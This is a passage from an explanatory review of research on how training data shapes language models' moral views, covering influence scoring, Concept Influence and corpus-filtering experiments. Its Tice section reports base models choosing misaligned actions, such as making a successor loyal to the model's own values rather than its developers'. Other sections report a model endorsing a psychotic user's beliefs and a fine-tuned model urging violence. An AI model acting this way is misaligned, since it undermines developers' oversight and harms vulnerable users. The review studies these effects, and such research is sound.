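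Even the weakest of these figures is far better than chance for facts, because only a tiny fraction of the 5 million sentences mention any particular pair of names. But most of the sentences in the top ten for a fact did not state it. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top tens had only one of the two names, and only 19% had both. Scaling every gradient to the same length also gave single names a lot of weight in very short sentences, so 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In a study of moral answers, a headline about five deaths could rank highly for the same reason.

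Many of the other misses were more relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A method that ranks such a sentence highly may be working correctly, even though the test counts the sentence as an error.

The figures in the table come from contrasting the correct and incorrect wordings. Scoring the correct wording alone did not reliably find the right text for "anymore" and "himself". This supports using a contrast between a consequentialist and a deontological answer.

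No method was best everywhere, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith might choose whichever method supports a desired claim about influence, even after other methods failed to support it. An advocacy group measuring its own effect on AI, or a company denying that it owes a publisher anything, would have a motive to do this. Naming the method and the comparison text before computing any scores would make this harder.

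### Why a moral outlook may fail the test's conditions

The test by Sindlinger and colleagues requires the property it studies to be *distinguishable*, so that a filter can separate text that has it from text that doesn't. The property must also be *independent*, meaning that the model learns it from particular examples and not from the way many examples combine. The researchers chose grammar and facts because these seemed likely to meet both conditions, but the facts only partly did.

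Text that conveys a moral outlook is much harder to identify than a grammatical pattern. A parser can find nearly every "himself" that refers back to a subject, but no parser can find every sentence from which a model might learn that a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's. Ceron and colleagues' classifier missed about 40% of left-leaning news articles, and political leaning is probably easier to recognise. If a filter for impartial concern missed a similar share, a retrained model could still learn the outlook from the remaining text.

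Independence may fail too. To answer that a hospital should treat the five patients before the one, a model needs some arithmetic, an understanding of death and injury, and a tendency to compare totals. It could learn each of these from different text that takes no position in ethics. There would then be no set of utilitarian documents for an influence method to find, and researchers would have no correct answer to check the scores against.

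Evidence from post-training also suggests that the signal shaping a model's values can be spread thinly across many examples. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a post on a study of Olmo 3, describes attempts to predict from a training set how a model's values would change. A random 1% of the examples gave much the same predictions as the full set, so the signal behind those predictions was probably present throughout the data. The study covered only example conversations and preference pairs, which are far more uniform than a web crawl.

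Some narrower tendencies may come closer to meeting the conditions. For example, a filter can easily find text that mentions GiveWell. The findings on facts are still a reason for caution, because a model trained without any mention of GiveWell could still recommend malaria nets.

### Influential text that lacks the thing learned

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a way to test influence scores even when nobody knows in advance which text matters. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, they trained small models on English Wikipedia and scored about 2.4 million sentences for their influence on 15 points of grammar. For each point, they set aside every sentence that directly showed the construction, deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, and trained the model again from scratch.

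Deleting these sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 random ones of similar length and vocabulary, for all 15 points of grammar in all five of the original models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The loss was also larger than when the researchers deleted the 60,000 sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the test. Accuracy on a point of grammar fell by a median of 11.4 points when they deleted its own influential sentences, but by only 0.3 points when they deleted those for another.

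The study answers the objection that influence scores merely find similar wording. Sentences that directly showed a construction made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential, and never more than 34.1%. For five constructions, the corpus contained enough direct examples for the researchers to delete 60,000 of those instead, and this hurt the model less than deleting the indirect ones, though the many direct examples left in the corpus may explain part of the difference. The influential sentences often shared only part of a construction's structure. If moral learning is similar, someone who scored only philosophy papers and effective-altruist forums could miss most of the influential text.

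The same procedure might work for moral answers. A researcher could score every document in a corpus for its influence on a model's answers to a set of dilemmas, set aside those that openly discuss ethics, delete the most influential of the rest and retrain the model. If consequentialist answers then became much rarer, this would show that ordinary writing is a source of them. The test wouldn't need a perfect filter for "consequentialist text", because it compares the result with that of deleting random text of the same kind.

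However, the grammar result is weak evidence about whether a small website could have a visible effect, because the 60,000 sentences were about 2.5% of the training text. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be nearly 150 billion tokens, about 500 times the size of the illustrative forum. Dai and colleagues caution that the scores don't predict how large an effect will be and may miss groups of sentences that can substitute for one another. The largest losses tended to occur where the original model had learned the grammar poorly. Checking the scores took 270 training runs of a model with only 67 million parameters.

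In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch between influential and obvious text in much larger models. They scored the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones that it had to work out in steps.

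The researchers looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents instead tended to show how to do a similar calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, for example, they included code and formulas for calculating slopes.

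Ruis and colleagues also found that a document's influence on one mathematical question often predicted its influence on others of the same type, which was mostly not the case for factual questions. They interpret this as evidence that the models learn general procedures from text and apply them to new numbers. The correlation was also mostly absent for questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so shared wording probably doesn't fully explain it.

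Moral answers could resemble either factual answers or calculations. A recommendation of a named charity may depend mostly on a few documents that contain its name, as a factual answer does. A judgment about a new dilemma may be more like a calculation, in which the model applies a way of comparing outcomes that it learned from many sources. Nobody appears to have tested whether the documents that make a model more willing to divert a trolley also make it more willing to favour the larger group in a question about scarce medicine. A strong correlation would suggest that the model uses a general procedure. To rule out shared vocabulary as the explanation, a researcher would also need questions that mention trolleys and medicine but involve no moral choice.

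Ruis and colleagues' design would need changing to study a small website. Their sample would include only about 240 documents from the illustrative forum and could easily miss the most influential post. They also scored only pretraining text, though the models answering the questions had been through post-training, so their rankings leave out anything the models learned from example conversations. That omission matters more for ethics than for arithmetic, because developers deliberately train models on how to answer moral questions.

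### Some document always ranks first

Even a perfectly accurate ranking may fail to explain a behaviour because, as *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out, every behaviour has a most influential example, whatever its real cause. The post describes how the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, began to endorse the beliefs of a user who showed signs of psychosis. The researchers scored the training pairs by comparing the model's internal activity on the two answers. The highest-scoring pair favoured going along with a request over refusing it, which seems to explain the behaviour. But the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusing, and the ranking couldn't show why pairs that favoured refusing did not outweigh those that favoured going along.

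The objection is stronger for moral philosophy, where a corpus contains arguments on every side. Suppose the LessWrong post defending consequentialism ranked first for the answer "push the person". A Kantian essay would probably rank near the bottom, and the ranking would not explain why the model gave the consequentialist answer instead of the Kantian one.

Ranking documents by influence can even obscure the main source of a model's moral leaning. In an invented example, the score F measures how far a model leans towards consequentialist answers. One essay defending utilitarianism raises F by 0.05, another attacking it lowers F by 0.05, and 1,000 ordinary pages about medicine, disasters and public spending each raise F by 0.001. The defence would rank first, with fifty times the influence of any ordinary page. But the two essays cancel out, and the ordinary pages together account for the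 entire increase of 1.

Adding up the scores for a whole slice of the corpus answers part of the objection. The total includes documents that have the opposite effect, and researchers can test its prediction by retraining. But it can't explain how a model turns mixed evidence into a general tendency, and overlapping sources are still a problem.

Opposing documents may also have more effect than a ranking suggests. When researchers trained an Olmo 3 model on chat conversations, its answers became safer. When they used only the half of the conversations that pushed toward safer answers, the answers became safer still, despite the smaller amount of training. The other half had therefore been offsetting part of the change.

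The post recommends predicting how a dataset will change a model before training on it. This is a stricter test because a ranking made afterwards can always seem to fit the outcome. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter paper on the same work by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a correlation of 0.74 between the predicted and actual changes when Olmo 3 trained on preference pairs. But many of the 265 values they tracked rise and fall with a model's general readiness to refuse requests, so a method that detected only that readiness would do quite well.

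### Scoring a trait instead of an answer

Another response is to change what the scores measure. An ordinary influence function measures influence on the whole answer, including parts unrelated to the trait of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on hateful and extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and added remarks on identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the training data by theme, and the ordinary influence function picked out themes such as legal terms and tax relief, which were more closely related to those remarks than to the violence.

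Their alternative uses the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can often find a direction in this space that corresponds to a trait, for instance by training a simple classifier to tell the activations for text that shows the trait from those for text that doesn't. If **v** is that direction and **a**(x) is the list of activations for a prompt x, the product **v** · **a**(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts this product in place of the probability of an answer:

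**influence of document z on the trait = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)**

The rest of the formula is the same as in the removal score, except for the factor 1/N, which is constant across documents. In the revenge example, the new scores picked out themes such as historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four fine-tuning datasets that can make a model's behaviour worse in general: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They scored every example for its influence on an "evil" trait, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned the model again and had another model rate its answers from 0 to 100. Removing those examples substantially reduced the rating in every case, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.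 Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20% of examples could make a model worse than training on everything. With insecure code, the rating was near 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on a small selection.

Methods that needed much less compute sometimes did as well. The simplest, a vector filter, measures how strongly the trait is present in each training example, without using gradients. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, probably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil even if training on it has bad effects.

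On real post-training data, however, the vector filter did best. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training on the full English set raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score and an "evil" rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. When they kept very little, it did slightly worse, but the difference was within the margin of error.

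These experiments partly address the objection about rankings. Scoring a trait makes a document less likely to rank first because of incidental wording, and retraining shows whether the highly ranked documents matter as a group. But some document will always rank first and another last, whether the score is for a trait or an answer, and we can't tell from the formula why one side outweighed the other.

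Kowal and colleagues have applied the method only to fine-tuning and post-training data. Half the examples in the four test datasets were deliberately bad, so the source they were looking for was concentrated. A pretraining corpus has billions of documents, and those that encourage impartial moral reasoning may be a tiny fraction. Scoring every document with gradients would take as much compute as it does for other influence functions. The vector filter needs less compute and can be used on far more text, but it might miss documents that teach a moral habit without displaying it, as happened with mathematics.

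A researcher would also need a direction inside the model that represents only consequentialism. A direction found by comparing utilitarians' essays with ordinary web pages might mostly represent academic prose, and Concept Influence would then attribute the model's moral outlook to the most academic-sounding documents. It would be safer to find the direction from pairs of answers to many dilemmas, with one answer in each pair appealing to consequences and the other to duties, both written in the same plain style and at the same length. Before using the direction to score documents, the researcher could check whether strengthening it changes the model's verdicts.

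## What happens when value-laden text is added to or removed from training?

Retraining a model with certain texts added or removed is the most direct way to test their influence, but nobody appears to have done this with consequentialist or effective-altruist writing. The closest experiments changed the training text about AI systems or animals, or limited the whole corpus to old books and newspapers.

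### Removing and adding writing about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, which tested the effect of writing about AI. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Besides the baseline, the filtered version and the version with added documents about well-behaved AI, they trained a fourth on ordinary text plus a similar volume of documents about badly behaved AI.

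To measure the effect, the researchers told each base model that it was an AI, described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 such questions based on writing about AI safety. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads to new situations.

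The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The post-training figures are for questions without any opening instruction about how to behave.

| Version | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
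| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The documents about well-behaved AI worked just as well on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the right responses to particular situations. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the others.

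Each version of the model was trained only once. The standard errors, mostly one or two points, measure variation across eight ways of laying out the questions, not across repeated training runs. Luck in training could plausibly explain some of a 6-point difference, but could hardly explain a 36-point difference.

All four versions then went through the same post-training, which used example conversations and preference pairs. Afterwards, the gap between the baseline and the filtered version on the article questions shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the opening instruction. The gap between the baseline and the version given extra text about well-behaved AI was still 22 to 29 points. The 4-to-10-point gap is the relevant figure for estimating what existing web text contributed to a finished assistant.

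### What else the filter removed

The filter used lists of terms to find general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. It removed praise of AI as well as warnings, so the experiment tested the removal of a topic more than the removal of an attitude. The equivalent for effective altruism would be to cut nearly everything about charity, including criticism of the movement. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, or about 46 billion tokens, which is roughly 150 times the size of the illustrative forum.

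Filtering may also remove knowledge that a model needs to recognise misconduct. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably did not know the considerations that bear on harmful acts by a deceptive AI. Their documents about well-behaved AI, by contrast, often described an AI considering a misaligned action and then rejecting it. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered base model scored higher than the baseline on traits such as manipulativeness and callousness, and its answers on ordinary traits were closer to random. The researchers interpret both results as further signs that the model had little idea how an AI should behave.

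Ignorance is unlikely to explain the main result, though. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a loss of knowledge should push the rate towards 50%. Filtering instead lowered it from 45% to 31%. The filtered model may have picked whichever option sounded more decent, as it might have done for a human character. That strategy would work less well on questions where the misconduct is hard to recognise.

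An experiment on moral views would face the same ambiguity. If a model trained without moral philosophy gave fewer consequentialist answers, it might have become less likely to compare outcomes, or it might only have failed to understand some of the words in the questions. A researcher could check by asking the model what a utilitarian would recommend. If it answered correctly but gave that recommendation less often as its own view, removing the text had affected more than its understanding.

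The filter's effect also depended on the rest of the corpus, as in the invented example with slices A and B. Filtering lowered the misaligned rate on article questions by 14 points in ordinary text, but by only 5 points, from 9% to 4%, in text that already contained the documents about well-behaved AI. Some of that difference arises because a rate of 9% has little room to fall. Still, a researcher who ran only the second comparison would have concluded that the existing discussion of AI hardly mattered.

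### Timing changes the result

Tice and colleagues also added documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the very end. Both late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, a tenth of the amount in the versions that had them throughout. These are the misaligned rates on the article questions:

| When the documents appeared | Good AI, base model | Good AI, after post-training | Bad AI, base model | Bad AI, after post-training |
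|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (baseline) | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Final billion tokens only | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

In the base models, the smaller amount had a larger effect when it came late. After post-training, a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout behaved better than the baseline, while a model trained on them only at the end behaved worse. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier for post-training to target. But they have no clear explanation for why the model trained on these documents throughout became much less misaligned at the start of midtraining, even though the proportion of such documents had not changed.

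A forum's posts would normally be scattered through a web crawl. An experiment that put them all in the last billion tokens of training would probably exaggerate their usual effect on a base model, and might get the direction of that effect wrong for the finished assistant. Still, five hundred million tokens is less than twice the size of the illustrative forum, so a collection of about that size can greatly change a model's behaviour if it comes late in training and closely matches the test.

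### Why writing about AI may be a special case

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario documents may have worked so well mainly because they closely matched the questions. They also tried about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. This had much less effect than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents. They also wrote stories about a virtuous character with a special name and then told the model that it was that character. The model's misaligned rate was lower than the baseline's, but it had also trained on filtered text, which lowers the rate by itself.

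The stories may have failed because they spend most of their words on plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't apply the lesson of a gentle story to a question about sabotage. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about the idea that models learn their morals mainly from fiction. Matlin and colleagues' influence scores linked literature to social reasoning, but a text can help a model understand people without changing which action it chooses.

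These results are also harder to apply to moral philosophy because the synthetic documents describe how an AI behaves, and the test identifies the model as an AI. On Anthropic's persona account, these documents directly describe the character the model has to play, whereas an essay on an effective-altruist forum describes what its human author thinks people should do.

The documents' effect on the model's character was also fairly narrow. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and callousness but made little difference to broad traits such as openness or agreeableness. After post-training, most of the differences between versions on the darker traits disappeared.

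### Animal welfare with the subject held constant

The Wikipedia study of animal-welfare edits could not separate the volunteers' point of view from their subject. *Assert, don't describe*, a follow-up with the same lead author, tried to do this using 1,000 pairs of passages, each about 140 characters long. Both passages in a pair covered the same topic, such as an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, and were meant to differ in only one of ten features of how they were written, such as whether the wording was emotional or neutral, or hedged or definite.

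For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had the feature and another copy on the 100 that lacked it. They used Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, and repeated every run with five random seeds. 100 passages contain only about 14,000 characters, so this is a small intervention on an already pretrained model.

The test consisted of 50 prompts with two prepared answers each. One answer favoured animal welfare. The other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion, such as that the choice belongs to the individual. The two answers shared most of their vocabulary about animals, so a model couldn't favour one just because training had made words like "cage" more probable. The score is the pro-welfare answer's average log-probability per token minus the other answer's, so a positive score means the model favoured the pro-welfare answer.

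| Feature of the training text | Change in score, Llama 1B | Change in score, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Definite claims | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotional words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Words of praise or blame | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Story structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present instead of distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
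| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

*Assert, don't describe* concludes that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes one, and it advises advocates to assert their positions. Nine of the effects on Llama would remain statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons, but only two or three of those on Mistral would. The five runs used the same passages, so they show that the effects don't depend on the random seed, but not whether other passages with the same features would produce them.

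A larger problem is that the table compares two fine-tuned models, and both may have moved in the same direction. Before any fine-tuning, each model already preferred the pro-welfare answer for 48 of the 50 prompts, with an average score of 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Most of the fine-tuning then lowered Llama's score. Emotional passages brought it down to 0.656 and unemotional ones to 0.485, so the positive effect of emotional words means only that they lowered the score less. Moral vocabulary did raise the score, to 0.891 for Llama and 0.753 for Mistral. The paper reports this pattern and notes that the useful question for a developer may be which writing preserves a stance the model already has.

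It is also unclear whether the successful passages asserted a moral position. In one pair, the definite passage reports that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" the presence of a trapped animal, while its counterpart refers to preliminary data. Neither passage expresses an opinion about how to treat the animal. The example for praise and blame expresses admiration for a crew member's competence. These passages might have worked through their style. The paper acknowledges that the pro-welfare answers in the test tend to be slightly more direct, and that the opposing answers contain more concessions. Training on confident prose could make the direct answers more likely, whatever they recommend. Testing the same models on answers with the styles reversed would show how much of the effect comes from style.

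The moral-vocabulary pair has the opposite problem, because it changes the substance as well as the words. One passage calls rescue a moral duty and neglect a form of cruelty, while the other cites a protocol and warns that an animal left in the shaft could cause an obstruction or contamination. This pair comes closest in the study to contrasting moral reasons, and it had one of the largest effects.

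The researchers tried two other methods before settling on this one. With MAGIC, the estimated effects shrank towards zero as the number of pairs grew from 100 to 1,000, and some of the largest changed sign. They think passages that differ in one feature produce such similar gradients that noise from the order of training outweighs the difference between them. Using influence scores to compare a consequentialist essay with a carefully matched deontological one might lead to the same problem.

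They also measured prediction error, as in the Wikipedia study. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. But the differences almost vanished when the researchers rewrote the pairs so that both passages contained nearly the same words about animals, so the models had been learning vocabulary instead of a stance.

If the finding about hedging held for pretraining, an essay that presents its conclusion as a probability with several caveats might influence a model less than a campaign leaflet. But the study provides little evidence about consequentialism, because a utilitarian who wants to reduce suffering and a deontologist who believes animals have rights would both choose most of the pro-welfare answers.

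### Replacing the whole corpus

Some researchers have changed nearly all of a model's training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) uses the term "vintage" for language models trained only on historical text. It presents one such model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Talkie's training corpus contains 260 billion tokens, none from after 1930, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. A twin model, talkie-web, was trained on modern web text.

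Effective altruism didn't exist in 1930, but consequentialism did, so the pair is less suited to a moral comparison than it seems. Jeremy Bentham published his main work on the subject in 1789, and John Stuart Mill published *Utilitarianism* in 1861. A corpus of old English books therefore probably contains the founding texts of utilitarianism, together with the sermons and reviews that attacked them. It lacks the modern literature on comparing charities and everything else written since 1930.

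No published study appears to have given the two models the same moral questions. The closest is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which compares Talkie with OpenAI's gpt-5.5. The researchers turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One is about whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paying job when her husband can already support the household, and why. Both models completed each sentence, and 240 people in the United States and Britain then tried to predict the answers of one of them.

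The researchers measured participants' opinion of the past. After interacting with Talkie, participants lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who interacted with gpt-5.5, the rating fell from 5.54 to 5.39. Participants evidently found Talkie's answers less admirable than they had expected. But the researchers chose the questions partly because they mattered in both periods, and selected a single answer to each from repeated samples. They warn that choices like these can create a contrast between two periods. They also had no criterion for separating consequences from duties.

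gpt-5.5 is a poor comparison for tracing the effect of text in any case, because it is a far more capable model with different post-training. Yakura and colleagues state that no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff date alone, and they attribute their result to the whole package of differences. Talkie's twin would remove some of these differences. Hugging Face's *talkie web 13b base hf* offers its weights for download, so outsiders could run the comparison. (The page describes the model as trained only on pre-1931 text, which seems to be copied from the older model's description.)

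### Why an old corpus differs in more than its date

Even the twins would differ in more than the date of their text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Of its 54 billion tokens, 97.7% came from one collection of digitised books, mostly from Harvard's library. Parliamentary debates made up 0.36% and court proceedings 0.07%. A web corpus has forums, product reviews and advice columns instead. If the older model gave fewer impartial answers, the reason might be that its text is older, or that books contain fewer arguments between strangers about what somebody ought to do.

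The text is also of lower quality. It comes from scanned pages, and the software that converts them often splits words at the ends of lines or mistakes library stamps for part of the text. Historical text is scarce too, so the researchers trained on their corpus about two and a half times over. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly and Talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a modern Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters. Some of the gap may come from questions about science that nobody knew in 1913. But a weaker model may also misunderstand a dilemma, and its errors could look like a different moral outlook.

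Talkie's training text spans a century, so its 1930 cutoff doesn't mean that it represents the opinions of 1930. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, suggests that the text probably leans towards the later decades because publishers produced more books then. In that test, Talkie was only moderately good at matching the style of a given decade, and some modern models did better. TypewriterLM's text comes mostly from the nineteenth century, so the two models could disagree about a moral question simply because they were trained on text from different decades.

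Modern ideas can also get into a historical model. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names the US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff. They also argue that ordinary post-training brings in modern language and assumptions, particularly when another AI rates the answers. To avoid this, they required every word of a response in TypewriterLM's post-training examples to appear in a passage written before 1914, apart from minor changes of form and a short list of function words such as "the". But they used Claude to write the instructions for their first 1,000 examples, and then had people check them. Comparing the moral judgments of Talkie and its twin would be safer with the base models, which have had no post-training.

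Because of these problems, a similarity between Talkie and its twin would be much more informative than a difference. If the base version of Talkie recommended cost-effective help for distant strangers about as often as its twin did, this would be good evidence that a model doesn't need effective-altruist writing to give such advice, unless modern text had leaked into Talkie's training data. If Talkie recommended giving to the local parish instead, the lack of effective-altruist writing could explain the result. But differences in genre, scanning quality and ability could explain it equally well, as could the lack of a century of newspaper reports on famine relief and vaccination.

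Comparing models trained on text from closer periods would help. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for financial forecasting, with a separate training cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024. The largest have 4 billion parameters. Trammell doubted that models trained on text from twenty years ago would give the same advice about charity as current ones, and these families could provide a rough test. Effective altruism emerged during the period they cover, and their training text would differ much less in kind and quality than scanned books differ from web pages. It would still vary somewhat, because the web changed a good deal in those years.

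### Reproducing a period's views

Models trained on historical text readily reproduce old prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", models with 107 million and 349 million parameters both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated demographic analysis and invented contradictory population figures. Given the opening of an ordinary news item from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

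The paper concludes only that a prompt can elicit this kind of writing, since the hostile samples began with a phrase that named the topic. The same caution applies to a model that completes "The greatest happiness of the greatest number" with a paragraph of Bentham. Completing the passage takes knowledge of the genre, and a model trained on both Bentham and his opponents could write in the style of either. To show a moral disposition, the model would have to favour one side when the prompt didn't indicate which.

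Looking inside a model doesn't get around this difficulty. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) trained a small model on 37 nineteenth-century novels by ten women, which deal largely with marriage, class, gender and morality. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features related to eleven social and moral categories. A feature for duty would show that the model distinguishes passages about duty from other passages, but not whether the model would keep a promise at the cost of someone's life.

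### Links that nobody has tested

Removing a broad topic from pretraining can change how a base model chooses between two actions, as the experiment on AI discussion shows. There seems to be no equivalent result for consequentialist and effective-altruist writing, so it is unknown whether a model trained without such websites and papers would answer dilemmas differently or recommend different charities. Removing them would cut far less text than Tice and colleagues did, and more of the overlapping text would remain.

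The experiments that added text about AI and animals used short texts that researchers wrote for the purpose. Real forum posts are longer and less direct, and they often come with replies that disagree. Nobody appears to have added a collection of real consequentialist essays to one model's pretraining and an equal amount of deontological writing to another's. That comparison would separate the effect of the moral view from the effect of training on more philosophy.

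It is also unclear whether a model that learned an opinion from human authors would adopt it when answering as an assistant. The documents about AI were better suited to this because they described the assistant's own kind of character. Essays addressed to human donors might have less effect, or a few post-training examples might be enough to connect them with the assistant's role.

Nobody has tested whether text that teaches a model one part of the outlook also teaches it the other. Text that teaches a model to recommend malaria nets might also make it more willing to push one person in front of a trolley to save five. It might instead make the model less willing, if the text includes the limits on acceptable means in MacAskill's definition.

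## How much of a model's moral outlook is set before post-training?

Consequentialist essays in a corpus can explain an assistant's answers only if their effect survives post-training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, post-training shrank the effect of removing text about AI but left most of the effect of adding it. Nobody appears to have run the same test with texts on moral philosophy, so the evidence comes from studies of related tendencies. Some researchers give different base models the same post-training and see whether the models still differ. Others measure how much one model changes between training stages.

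### Reward models and the models they come from

A *reward model* is a language model that a developer has converted into a judge. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

**probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

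Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Once the rewards fit the pairs reasonably well, the developer can use the reward model to score an assistant's answers in reinforcement learning. If the judge has a leaning, the assistant will tend to pick it up.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half about the greatest thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half about the worst, and recorded the reward for every token in each model's vocabulary. They compared how the models ranked words about *agency* (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and *communion* (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

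For answers about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for answers about the worst thing. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, yet the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Even in the Llama-based models, though, communion words outnumbered agency words in the top ten, by an average of 3.7 to 2.3.

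The researchers also found differences on five moral dimensions. When the question was about the greatest thing, words about authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. Only the difference on care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Loyalty words ranked higher in the Gemma-based models both times, so this may reflect how readily a model produces those words more than any approval of loyalty.

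To find where the agency and communion leanings began, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the small models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same words. The pattern was there in the instruction-tuned versions and also in the base versions. They then compared the instruction-tuned versions across their whole shared vocabulary. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q the probability that Llama gives to it, the word's score is

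**½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).**

The first factor keeps scores near zero for words that neither model would use. A word with probabilities of 1% and 30% scores about 0.53, while one with probabilities of 0.0001% and 0.003%, which have the same ratio, scores about 0.00005. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

### How much preference data narrows the gap

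The researchers also trained their own reward models from the two small models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap, while the source of the pairs made little difference. Counteracting the gap seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more.

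Other differences were harder to remove. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another research group had a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method was designed to preserve each model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

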